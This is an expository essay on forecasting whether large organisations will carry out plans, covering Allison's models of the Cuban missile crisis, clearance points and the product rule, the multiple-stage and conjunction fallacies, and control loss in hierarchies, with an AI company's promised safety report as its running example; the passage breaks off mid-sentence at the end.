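# How well large organisations carry out coordinated plans, and how to forecast what they will do

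## What is being forecast, and three ways to picture an organisation

Institutional forecasting is the practice of estimating how likely a government, company or other large organisation is to do a particular thing by a particular date. Intelligence analysts, investors and journalists do it, as does anyone who wonders whether a regulator will act before an election. Most such estimates treat the organisation as a unitary actor, as if it were one person with one set of goals. This simplification is convenient and often good enough, but political scientists and management scholars have been describing how it fails for more than half a century. A forecaster who knows these failures can sometimes tell in advance when to avoid it.

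Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has promised a public safety report on its newest model, and a forecaster is asked whether it will appear by 31 December. A forecaster who answers yes is making four claims: that the company wants the report to appear, that somebody with the authority to publish it decides to do so, that the staff then write it, check it, get legal approval and release it, and that they finish in time. Any of these can fail even if the earlier ones hold. An executive may sincerely want a report but never put it on an agenda, and legal review may take two months after a firm decision to publish. Outsiders have plenty of speeches and interviews, but these are mostly evidence of what the company wants, and the forecaster has to predict whether the report will be out by the deadline.

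Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the organisation's leaders want the report published, an 80% chance that they decide to publish it if they want it, an 80% chance that staff carry out the decision if it is made, and a 70% chance that the report is on time if they do. Multiplying these gives about a 40% chance that the report comes out on time, and every further approval needed would lower it. The forecaster should then add a little probability for each way the report might appear even if nobody at the top wanted it, such as a court ordering it or a department sending one out every year.

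This report uses three terms repeatedly. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to the present one to learn from. Here it might be technology companies' promises to publish documents by a given date. Choosing a class takes judgement, because the same event belongs to many classes (promises by this company, first-ever reports by any company) and the outcome may be more common in some than in others. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in the reference class. If companies had kept 26 of 40 such promises on time, the base rate would be 65%. The prior is the probability a forecaster starts from before weighing evidence specific to the case, such as news that the report's main author has resigned. A base rate is a natural prior, though a forecaster may adjust it if the class is small or fits badly. In this example, multiplying the probabilities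 of the four claims gives 40%, compared with the base rate of 65%. The gap is useful because it means that either the forecaster was too pessimistic about one of the claims or the 40 past promises were easier to keep than this one.

### One blockade, three explanations

Which links a forecaster should be pessimistic about depends on how they picture the organisation. Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) sets out three pictures and uses each to explain why the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962. The United States had discovered that month that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. President Kennedy, who put the chance of disaster between one in three and even, announced the naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew the missiles soon afterwards.

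Allison uses chess as a comparison. Someone who saw only the moves, projected on a screen, would assume that a single player was choosing them to win. After several games, they might suspect instead that the moves came from a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed procedure, or from a group of players with different aims who bargained over every move.

The picture of an organisation as a single player is called the unitary actor, and Allison thought that most analysts of foreign policy used it without noticing. The analyst finds a goal for which the action was a sensible means and treats the action as explained. Two such analysts, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, reasoned that the Soviet force in Cuba was too big and too expensive for defending the island, so its purpose must have been to offset American superiority in nuclear weapons. The blockade can be explained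 in the same way. Kennedy's advisers, known as the ExCom, considered doing nothing, diplomacy, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, invasion, an air strike and a blockade. The blockade was firmer than inaction and less rash than an attack, it left the next move to Khrushchev, and it put any clash at sea in the Caribbean, where the United States was strongest. Of the three pictures, only this one helps a forecaster account for changes in incentives. When an option's drawbacks grow, the actor becomes less likely to choose it, and this can happen within days, whatever the organisation did last year.

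In the alliance-of-organisations picture, each organisation follows routines, which are standing procedures that it uses by default and can start quickly. Leaders choose among the existing routines and can change them only slightly. Allison's evidence for this picture consists of dates and details that the unitary-actor picture leaves unexplained. A CIA agent in Cuba saw the rear of a strategic missile on 12 September, but such reports normally took nine to twelve days to reach Washington, and on 19 September the intelligence chiefs concluded that the Soviet Union would not send offensive missiles. On 4 October a committee ordered a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the plane did not bring back photographs until 14 October, after the CIA and the Air Force had quarrelled over whose pilots should fly.

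The ExCom wanted a small, "surgical" air strike. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba and proposed at least 500 sorties, partly because its manuals classed the missiles as mobile. The missiles could be moved, but Allison notes that moving and reassembling one took six days. By the time anyone had checked this, the blockade was in force.

The British ambassador suggested to Kennedy that the Navy should intercept Soviet ships closer to Cuba, to give Khrushchev more time. Kennedy agreed and gave the order over the Navy's protests, and according to the published accounts, the Navy moved the line. Allison compared the reported position of the first boarding, 180 miles north-east of Nassau, with the Navy's original arc, 500 miles from the eastern tip of Cuba, and concluded that the line had never moved. He granted that his reconstruction was partly speculative,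 and historians have since had records that he lacked. If he was right, the Navy failed to carry out a president's direct order in time, even during a grave crisis.

A forecaster who thinks in routines therefore expects the next action to look much like the last one and to come at the organisation's usual pace. They expect it to go badly if it is new or needs several organisations to coordinate precisely. Options that nobody has rehearsed may not be available. In 1914, by Allison's account, the Tsar could mobilise the whole Russian army or none of it, because no one had prepared a partial mobilisation. Large departures from habit do happen, and Allison expected them mainly after disasters, during long and severe budget shortages, or when a leader bent on change has new money to spend.

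In the bargaining picture, a government's actions come out of haggling among the people at the top. They hold different jobs, see different sides of a problem and share power, so the government may do something that none of them intended. In October 1962, congressional elections were a few weeks away, and Republicans had made Cuba their main issue. Kennedy had responded by denying that Cuba had offensive missiles and committing himself to act if any appeared. John McCone, the head of the CIA, had told him privately in August that he suspected the Soviet Union was preparing to send some, but Kennedy put this down to McCone being a hawk, and the CIA was slow to press the point. After a U-2 on loan to the Chinese Nationalists went down over mainland China on 9 September, a committee steered flights away from western Cuba, where another loss would have embarrassed the president. When photographs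 revealed the missiles, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that "a missile is a missile" and that the military balance had hardly changed. But Kennedy had staked his authority on there being no missiles in Cuba, so he had to act.

This picture includes things that someone studying only goals or procedures would miss. Replacing two people in the room may change the outcome, even if the stakes and procedures stay the same. People's positions follow their jobs closely enough to be predictable, especially on budgets. In the American services' fight over the B-36 bomber, nobody was surprised when an admiral testified that the plane was a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary testified that it could do the work of armies.

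Allison expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971, and revised it with Philip Zelikow in 1999. The article's three models are the Rational Policy Model, the Organizational Process Model and the Bureaucratic Politics Model. Hood (2020) calls the first two the Rational Actor Model and the Organisational Behaviour Model in *Crisis Management and Decision-Making*, a review of the 1999 edition. The plainer names (unitary actor, routines, bargaining) avoid this inconsistency.

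### What the critics left standing

*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) gives the fullest criticism. It argues that Allison's version of the unitary actor was too simple to be a fair test of the idea. His actor seems to pursue one goal at one moment, it faces no uncertainty, and it has no opponent who reasons in return. Once the model includes several goals, a longer period, uncertainty and a reasoning opponent, even a perfectly unified actor can produce results that look like muddle. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

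In their inspection game, the United States can inspect Cuba closely or casually, and the Soviet Union can install missiles or hold back. The United States gets 1 for catching missiles by close inspection, −1 for inspecting closely when there are none, −1 for missing missiles through casual inspection, and 2 for inspecting casually when there are none. The Soviet Union prefers to install missiles if inspection is casual and hold back if it is close, so for every pair of moves, one side would rather switch. The only stable solution is for both to act at random with fixed probabilities. If q is the probability that the Soviet Union installs missiles, close inspection is worth q − (1 − q) to the United States and casual inspection is worth −q + 2(1 − q), and the two are equal when q is 3/5. Even a Soviet Union of one mind would therefore be deliberately unpredictable. So when an organisation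 surprises a forecaster or arrives at a result that everyone dislikes, that is not by itself evidence that it is divided.

Bendor and Hammond make two arguments against the picture of an organisation as a set of routines. The weaker one is that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. If each year's decision depends on the last by the rule xₜ₊₁ = 3.7xₜ(1 − xₜ), starting from 0.4, the next four values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, with no pattern that an observer could use. The logic is sound, though they say they are not attributing such rules to any real agency. "Tomorrow will resemble today" is therefore still a good default, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

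The stronger argument is that routines allow large organisations to act at all. Allison compared organisations that rely on routines with a perfectly rational individual and found them clumsy. In 1947 Herbert Simon, who founded the theory Allison drew on, had compared them with real individuals, who forget things and can attend to only one matter at a time. By that standard, a fire brigade's drill is a great achievement. The United States could hardly have found the missiles, or blockaded an island, if it had had to invent every procedure that week. Organisations can also be more dependable than their parts. The Navy had several teams work separately on a key component of its Polaris missile. If each of n independent teams succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 87.5% for three teams that each have a 50% chance. Allison's lesson for forecasting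 therefore has two parts: a suitable routine is a reason to raise the probability of action, sometimes by a lot, and the lack of one is a reason to lower it.

The bargaining model has drawn the harshest criticism. Stephen Krasner objected in 1972, in passages that Bendor and Hammond quote, that a president picks most of the other players, sets the rules, and can compel the bureaucracy to bring him alternatives when he gives an issue his time. He has little reason to bargain with people he can dismiss. Bendor and Hammond add that much of what looks like bargaining may be argument among people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. They find little sign in the ExCom of the usual marks of politics, such as logrolling, leaks and splitting the difference. They also note that the maxim "where you stand depends on where you sit" fails for McNamara, who was milder than most of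 his generals, and argue that Allison produced no evidence that Kennedy preferred any other option to the blockade.

That last point goes a little too far. In the 1969 article, Allison reports that most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first preferred the air strike. They dropped it partly because of a moral objection to a surprise attack and partly because the Air Force estimated that it could not promise a clean result. The second reason concerns organisational routines. The critics are right that, of the three models, bargaining explains the choice of the blockade least well.

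The bureaucratic politics picture does better under other conditions. In a 1975 study that Bendor and Hammond cite, Wilfrid Kohl tested several models of American foreign policy and found that bureaucratic politics flourished largely where the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. Subordinates with friends outside the hierarchy, in Congress for instance, can also force a president to bargain. The missile crisis, with a president attending to little else for thirteen days, was close to the worst place to look for bureaucratic politics. It was also a poor test of the other pictures, because one case chosen for its drama can't show how often each picture is right. Allison himself called his three accounts exercises in generating hypotheses. The criticism does little damage to his method or to the observations about timing and rehearsed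 options, with the qualification that routines help as well as hinder.

### Why outsiders see more order than there is

Outsiders tend to favour whichever of the three pictures shows the most coordination. Robert Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) lists fourteen hypotheses about how states misread one another, and Hypothesis 9 is that actors see the behaviour of others as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". Jervis gives two main reasons. People dislike admitting that an event falls outside their theory, so they treat accidents and side-effects as part of the pattern. They also see another government's finished policies but not the quarrels and misunderstandings that went into them, and they construct a rational explanation for those policies even though they know that no such explanation would fit their own side's.

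In labour disputes, Jervis notes, union and management may each wrongly believe that a head office controls the other. Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each tended to regard the other party as the disciplined one. Two diplomatic cases that he gives under neighbouring hypotheses illustrate the same thing. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively on their own initiative while their governments were trying to settle the dispute, and each government assumed that the other's agents were following orders. In 1918, the Allies thought Japan was ready to intervene in Siberia without American consent, because their ambassadors had mostly talked to the foreign minister, who belonged to the minority that favoured it.

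This is a hypothesis supported by cases. Jervis collected instances in which observers had erred, but did not compare them with instances in which observers had assumed discipline and been right. His work therefore suggests which way to adjust a forecast, but not by how much. A forecaster's first impression of a distant organisation probably overstates its unity, and the less the forecaster knows about its internal workings, the greater the overstatement is likely to be.

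### Consistent results without a plan

An organisation's actions can follow a steady pattern for years without anyone having planned it, though the steadiness makes it look planned. Henry Mintzberg and James Waters, in *Of Strategies, Deliberate and Emergent* (1985), defined a strategy as a pattern in a stream of actions, which leaves open whether anybody intended it. In their terms, a strategy is perfectly deliberate only if the organisation had precise intentions beforehand, virtually all its members shared them, and the result came out exactly as intended, with no interference from markets, technology or politics. They doubted that any real strategy meets all these conditions. An emergent strategy is a pattern that forms without an intention behind it. For example, one unit tries something, it works or at least does no harm, others copy it, and after some years the organisation has a policy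 that nobody adopted. Mintzberg and Waters placed most real strategies between the two extremes.

The Soviet missile force is a large-scale example. American analysts in the 1950s predicted first a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but neither gap appeared. The Soviet Union built few intercontinental missiles but enough medium-range ones to destroy its European targets three times over. Allison pointed out that until 1960 the missiles were controlled by the Soviet Ground Forces, whose mission was war in Europe. A service that kept buying weapons for the war it had always prepared for would produce such an arsenal without any grand design against Europe. Allison did not prove this explanation, but it is plausible and accounts for both the excess of medium-range missiles and the shortage of intercontinental ones, a combination that a single Soviet strategist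 would have had trouble justifying.

Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen went further in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972). They had in mind universities and, more generally, any organisation whose members are unsure what they want, do not quite understand how their procedures produce results, and drift in and out of decisions. They argued that four streams flow more or less independently through such organisations: problems, solutions awaiting a problem, participants, and occasions when the organisation has to choose something. An occasion for choice is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have, and the outcome depends heavily on what is in the can at the time.

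They turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. The simulated organisation often reached a decision without solving anything, either because it chose before any problem was attached to the choice or because the problems had moved to another choice. Its decisions did not usually resolve problems. A simulation proves only that such behaviour follows from its assumptions, which suit a faculty senate better than an army at war. Still, this one gives forecasters a reason to look at calendars. In organisations where attention drifts, a proposal may pass because its sponsor was in a meeting with half an hour to spare, so its merits will be a poor guide to its chances.

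Someone who infers a plan from a pattern in an organisation's actions will expect the organisation to defend the pattern when circumstances change, and to take the next step in the plan. If the pattern emerged from habit and copying, there is no next step, and a new budget rule or the departure of one manager may end the pattern.

### Choosing a picture

Which picture to use depends on a few facts about the case, starting with who has the authority to act. If one person can bring about the result by signing something, and is paying attention, the forecaster can usually treat the organisation as a unitary actor and reason from that person's goals and the downsides of each option. Kennedy's choice of a blockade was such a case. Attention matters as much as formal power, because a chief executive who could order something but has forgotten about it leaves the matter to others.

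Execution should be forecast separately from the decision, because one person may make a decision but many people have to carry it out. If the organisation has done the same thing recently, and the staff and timetable it used still exist, the forecaster should expect something like the previous performance, including the delays. If it has not, the likely failures are lateness and a result that resembles what the organisation already knew how to do. If Allison was right about the blockade line, each of the two pictures explains part of what happened within a single week. One man chose the blockade, and the navy followed a manual when positioning its ships.

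The bargaining picture fits when several participants can each block or reshape the result, particularly when they have backers whom the leader cannot dismiss. Evidence can settle their disputes about means, but if they disagree about goals, they have to compromise or leave the dispute unresolved. A coalition may also break up before it acts. For similar reasons, Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis*, a formal method for analysing crises, distinguish coalitions from single collective actors and treat forming a coalition as a decision that may fail.

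The promised safety report shows how much the answers can differ. If the company issued such a report with each of its last four models, and a standing team writes them, the forecaster can almost ignore whether the chief executive is sincere and look at how late the earlier reports were. If this would be the company's first such report, and the research, legal and product departments must all agree on what it reveals, the promise is evidence about the first of the four claims but very little evidence about the other three.

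## Counting the approvals and steps a plan needs

A clearance point is a point at which one participant must agree before a plan can go on. If the company's research, legal and product departments must all agree before its first safety report can come out, the plan has three. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky counted 70 in a single federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. They multiplied together the chances of agreement at each point, and the result became a famous argument for expecting public programmes to fail. Every extra approval is a risk, but the risks add up much more slowly than their calculation implies.

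### The Oakland programme

The Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency founded in 1965 to help depressed areas, chose Oakland for a concentrated effort to reduce unemployment, which was worst among young black men. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011) describes a plan in which the agency would pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand, and hire minority workers into permanent jobs. The money had come through, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little visible conflict, yet after several years almost nothing had happened on the ground. According to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (1973), a book published in 1968 had left readers with the impression that the plan was working. Pressman and Wildavsky's research project, which involved hundreds of interviews over four years, found that it was not.

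They wrote that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character": participants had to give approvals and then stick to what they had agreed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports that the EDA set up a special task force, mostly of young staff, to hurry the Oakland projects along. The agency's Washington staff did not share the task force's sense of urgency, and Miernyk found no evidence that it sped anything up. Few of the unemployed had the skills the projects called for, so the plan also needed training schemes, which brought in the Department of Labor. Adding training as an objective therefore added a participant with its own procedures and the power to delay the plan.

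Pressman and Wildavsky went through the programme's history and marked each point at which it needed an agreement to continue. They found 30 of these decision points. Several participants often had to consent at the same point, and counting each consent separately gave a total of 70 clearances.

By the end of 1972, Miernyk reports, the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland, and Pressman and Wildavsky regarded the whole effort as a failure except for one small health centre. The mayor, John Reading, protested in a letter to the *New York Times* that the terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40% of them for minorities. His figure came from the Port of Oakland, which was an interested party, and Miernyk could not check it because the regular employment statistics covered five counties. But if the terminal did employ people, it must eventually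 have received the approvals it needed. A forecaster in 1966 should have given a much lower probability that the terminal would be built within three years than that it would ever be built.

### The product rule

Suppose that a plan needs n approvals, that each comes through with probability p, and that no approval affects any other. The forecaster multiplies the n chances together, as with the four claims about the safety report, so the chance of getting every approval is

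P = pⁿ

The table applies the rule to a plan with 10 clearance points and one with 70, and gives the number of points at which the chance of success falls below one half.

| Chance of each approval | All of 10 | All of 70 | Points at which success becomes less likely than failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.0000002 | 4 |

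If 70 officials must approve a plan and each independently says yes nine times out of ten, the plan succeeds about once in 1,600 attempts, even though most people would consider such officials cooperative. For even odds, each official must refuse no more than about once in a hundred times.

Later research supports the claim that additional clearance points make plans harder to carry out. Sabatier's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research* (1986) reviews more than twenty cases, including the commissions that California set up in the 1970s to protect its coast. The commissions did better at protecting scenic views than at opening beaches to the public. They had enough legal authority to protect views, but public access required the cooperation of at least six other agencies. If each of six agencies independently cooperates with probability 0.9, the chance that all of them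 do is 0.53. The comparison is imperfect, since refusing permission to build is probably easier than providing a path to the sea, whoever is in charge. Sabatier was also assessing a framework he had helped design, although other people had chosen most of the cases.

### Why the rule is too pessimistic

Governments complete programmes with dozens of clearance points far more often than once in 1,600 attempts, so at least one of the rule's assumptions must be wrong. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, argued that Pressman and Wildavsky had used only one piece of probability theory, the multiplication of independent chances. She added the rules for alternatives and for conditional probabilities (the chance of one thing given that another has happened), and became much more optimistic. Her analysis covers four tactics that people in charge of programmes use: persistence, packaging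 several clearances together, starting a bandwagon, and settling for a reduced policy.

Suppose an official agrees with probability 0.9, and a second request has the same chance as the first. Both requests fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so one retry raises the chance of approval at each point from 0.9 to 0.99, and the chance of getting through all 70 points from 0.0006 to about 0.49. With two retries it is 0.93. But a refusal is usually evidence about how the official will respond next time. An official who was busy may well agree next month, while one whose budget the plan threatens probably won't. If a second request works only half the time, the chance of approval rises to just 0.95 at each point and 0.03 for the whole plan. To estimate how much asking again will help, a forecaster therefore needs to know why people have been refusing.

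Persistence can also work over much longer periods. Early evaluations of American compensatory education, a federal programme for disadvantaged pupils, found serious deficiencies. According to Sabatier, its supporters used those findings to strengthen the law and build political support, and after a decade researchers judged the programme more favourably. He thought the usual four-to-six-year study was too short to detect this kind of learning.

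Retries take time, however, which the product rule leaves out. If 70 approvals come one after another and each takes a week, the plan needs sixteen months even if nobody refuses. If every participant has to be asked twice, it needs more than two and a half years. For a question with a deadline, the forecaster should count only the retries that fit before it.

Packaging reduces the number of separate decisions. Legislators do this when they combine many measures into one bill, and the sponsors of an AI law may do the same. Grouping 70 clearances into ten packages, each with a 0.9 chance of approval, gives the whole plan a chance of about 0.35, or 0.90 with one retry per package. These figures assume that a package of seven items is as easy to approve as a single item. If participants examine each item and reject the package when they dislike any of them, each package has a chance of 0.9⁷,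 or 0.48, and the chance of all ten passing falls back to 0.0006. Packaging works when people accept an item they dislike to get one they want, or when they do not look closely.

A bandwagon starts when each agreement makes the next more likely. Suppose the first participant agrees with probability 0.7, and each agreement halves the next participant's chance of refusing, from 0.3 to 0.15 to 0.075 and so on. The chance that everyone agrees is then about 0.51, whether there are ten participants or 70, because almost all the risk comes from the first few. When forecasting a plan of this kind, it is much more useful to know who has already agreed than how many people have still to be asked.

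Approvals can also be correlated because participants are responding to the same circumstances, even if none of them influences another. Suppose that half of all plans meet a favourable political climate, in which each participant agrees with probability 0.99, and half meet an unfavourable one, in which each agrees with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all 70 agree is now about 0.25, roughly 400 times what the product rule gives. Nearly half the plans in the good climate succeed, and practically none of the others do. If the first ten participants agree, the climate is more likely to be good, and the probability that the eleventh will agree rises to 0.97.

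Approvals can also be negatively correlated. When pleasing one participant means annoying another, the chance that both agree is lower than the product of their separate probabilities. The Oakland projects had to be financially sound and also had to employ people with few skills, and a tenant who satisfied the EDA's accountants may have been less willing to hire such people.

Bowen's fourth tactic, reducing the policy, works because participants who dislike a plan will often ask for changes instead of stopping it. Suppose that each of 70 participants accepts the plan as it stands with probability 0.9, demands a cut with probability 0.09 and blocks it with probability 0.01. Some version then survives with probability 0.49, but the original survives intact with probability only 0.0006. A surviving plan will have been cut about six times, and if each cut removes a tenth of what remains, about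 half is left. The probability that some safety report appears can therefore be much higher than the probability that the report the chief executive described appears.

Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the original calculation and concluded that the supposed proof depends on its assumptions and the way the sums are done, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. The table above supports his first point, since lowering p from 0.99 to 0.9 makes success nearly 800 times less likely. The second point is the most damaging, because Pressman and Wildavsky counted the clearances carefully but had no records of how often officials in such positions agree. A forecaster would need hundreds of comparable decisions to tell a refusal rate of one in a hundred from one in twenty. Alexander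 also suggested that success may require organisations to depend on one another. This would reverse part of the original argument, because participants who need each other have a reason to keep agreeing.

O'Toole complains that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and fitted the theory to it afterwards. They counted clearances in a programme they already knew was in trouble, and without similar counts for programmes that went well, nobody can say whether 70 is unusually many. Some steps are also not approvals. If employers could not use the people the programme was meant to help, it would have failed even with all 70 clearances. Sabatier also credits Pressman and Wildavsky with the broader observation that every policy rests on a theory of cause and effect that may be wrong. He thought Bowen was right that the analysis of veto points was more complicated than they had supposed, but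 he still ranked both of their ideas among the most important in the field.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters outside government make the same mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an article on the Alignment Forum, recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive, from the early free-for-all to the endgame, and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

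The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence that 2% was wrong than Trump's eventual victory is, because unlikely things sometimes happen. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, and the estimates for the last two stages should have allowed for that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, called this way of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and found three errors in it. People multiply unconditional probabilities when they should estimate each stage on the assumption that all the earlier ones went well. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages. And they prefer moderate probabilities, so almost any outcome looks improbable once it is split into enough stages. For a plan with 70 steps to have a 90% chance of success, each step needs a probability of about 0.9985, and few people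 would be willing to give an estimate that high.

Even a forecaster who knows the first error may not correct it fully. Yudkowsky suspected that people who imagine the early stages going well change their minds less than people who have seen them go well. He concluded that the method was doomed and advised against using it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a future society could revive someone frozen after death. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, as Yudkowsky demanded. He had left out other routes because he knew of none with a serious chance, and he had wanted the answer to be high. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes vividly enough, and that his first version had contained so many categories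 of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

Kaufman's best argument for the method comes from sales. Businesses often predict how many people will buy something by estimating the share who pass each step on the way, and he thought these estimates do fairly well, and much better than guessing the overall share directly. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible and fits Alexander's criticism. Multiplying works well when someone has measured the rates, but badly when they are guesses that lean towards the middle. A business can observe thousands of customers at every step, whereas Silver had few comparable candidates to learn from, and Pressman and Wildavsky had no approval rates at all.

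*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, describes the opposite mistake, in which adding alternative routes can make an estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. Few readers would object to any one of those 5% estimates, but if the true figure for each is 1%, the combined chance is just under 10%.

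### Stories that sound too likely

People also tend to find detailed stories more probable than vague ones, although adding a detail can never raise a story's probability. "A rival's model causes an accident, and the company then publishes its safety report by December" cannot be likelier than "the company publishes its safety report by December", because the second statement is true whenever the first is. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy and found it even among professional forecasters. In 1982 they asked one group for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another for the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave higher estimates.

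The conjunction fallacy makes a plan look too likely when forecasters judge it as a whole, because the details make it easy to picture. The multiple-stage fallacy makes it look too unlikely when they split it into stages, give each a cautious probability and multiply. Someone who has just learned about one error may commit the other, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns that long chains of stages may sound especially persuasive to readers who know about the conjunction fallacy. Kaufman ended his post by asking for more examples of the multiplication method succeeding or failing, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough to show which error is usually larger. It is therefore sensible to estimate both ways and compare the results.

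### A procedure

The example is again the promised safety report, but this time it is a first report and several departments must approve it. The numbers are invented.

1. List the steps that the plan really needs, including those that nobody has to approve, and merge any that one person will settle in one sitting. Here the leaders must assign staff, the researchers must finish a draft, the legal department must agree, the product department must agree, and the company must publish by 31 December.

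2. Give each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones have succeeded. The forecaster might choose 0.85 for the staff, 0.8 for the draft, 0.7 for the lawyers, 0.95 for the product department and 0.85 for the date. The figure for the product department is high because a text that has satisfied the lawyers will probably contain little that could embarrass the product. The product of the five is 0.38.

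3. Mark the steps that someone can retry before the deadline. If the lawyers reject the first draft, there may be time for one revision, with a 0.6 chance of satisfying them. This raises their step to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and the total to 0.48.

4. Add the other routes, counting each only for the cases in which the main route fails. Suppose that when the full report stalls, there is a 10% chance that the company puts out a short version to keep its promise, and that the question as worded would count it. This adds 0.1 × 0.52, for a total of about 0.53.

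5. Compare the total with a direct estimate that ignores the steps, preferably a base rate, which was 65% in the earlier example. If most of the promises behind that figure concerned documents that the companies had produced before, a first report deserves a lower number and 53% may be about right. If the forecaster can find no such difference, the final estimate should move most of the way towards 65%, because that figure comes from 40 known outcomes and the other comes from a string of guesses.

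## Checking whether orders and units will hold together

An approved plan can still fail if the people carrying it out receive orders that differ from what the leaders decided, or if they receive accurate orders but do not act together. Economists have mostly studied the first problem with mathematical models of hierarchies and the second with laboratory experiments on small groups of students. This research helps forecasters judge which organisations are more likely to carry out a plan, but it does not give a probability they can use directly.

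### How much of an order survives

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson argued that firms stop growing because their leaders lose control as they add levels of management. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate his model before extending it. Control, in Williamson's sense, is the share of a superior's intention that a subordinate actually fulfils. If this share is a at every level, and nobody makes good the losses, the share that survives k hand-offs is

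aᵏ

and the control loss is 1 − aᵏ. An order that passes from a chief executive through five layers of managers to the staff goes through six hand-offs. If a is 0.9, the staff carry out 0.9⁶, or 0.53, of what the chief executive intended.

This 0.53 is a share of an intention, not a probability. A safety report can come out on time but cover only half of what the chief executive had in mind, just as participants can cut a plan before approving it.

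Williamson's evidence that losses accumulate came from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and arguments along a chain by word of mouth. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and some opinions were reversed, yet participants often believed they had left out only minor details. Bartlett also had eighteen people redraw a picture of an owl, each working from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Nearly all later experiments of this kind have had similar results. But an employee who is unsure of an instruction can usually reread the email or ask, so the experiments are stronger evidence that errors build up than for any particular value of a.

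Information is lost in the same way as it goes up the hierarchy. If there are six hand-offs on the way up to the chief executive and six on the way back down, and each loses a tenth of what remains of the relevant facts or the order, about 28% is left after the round trip (0.9¹²). The economist Kenneth Boulding thought the leaders of large, authoritarian organisations were the most likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

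Removing levels does not always help, because each manager then supervises more people. With ten subordinates per manager, an order reaches a hundred workers in two hand-offs, and with five it needs three. If each hand-off preserves a fraction a = 0.9 of the order, the flatter structure preserves 0.81 of it and the taller one 0.73. But if managers with only five subordinates supervise them well enough to raise a above 0.93, the taller structure preserves more.

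### What repairs the losses

Few organisations could function if they lost a tenth of every order at every level, so their members must be correcting many of the errors. One way is through feedback. If managers at each level check the work and restore half of what has gone missing, a rises from 0.9 to 0.95, and the share that survives six hand-offs rises from 0.53 to 0.74. Shared training helps by leaving less for the order to convey. If trained staff would do half of what the chief executive wants without being told, only the other half depends on the order, and the share carried out is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.53, or 0.77. An established routine that suits the task has a similar effect. Direct inspection shortens the chain, since a chief executive who reads the draft report bypasses five layers of managers for that document.

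Economists disagree about how far such repairs can go. In a 1980 model by Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, effective monitoring allows firms to grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the model, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than the original. They are right about a chain in which each person hears only from the one before. But a subordinate who has also read the board's minutes has a second source and can correct a superior's mistake.

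Their extension of Williamson's model is more pessimistic than his. They simulated a boss and a worker who exchange orders, questions and answers, with a little random distortion each time, and who never lie or shirk. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, and it did the same in the other two when they ran for longer. Control had not collapsed in an earlier version, where the worker's answers got worse in proportion to the boss's questions. They thought this unrealistic, cited experiments in which people distort material more when it makes less sense to them, and raised the relationship to the power of 1.2. They concede that the model proves nothing. A badly informed leader may ask the wrong questions and become worse informed, but the collapse appeared only after they changed the exponent, so it is no reason to expect less of a particular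 company.

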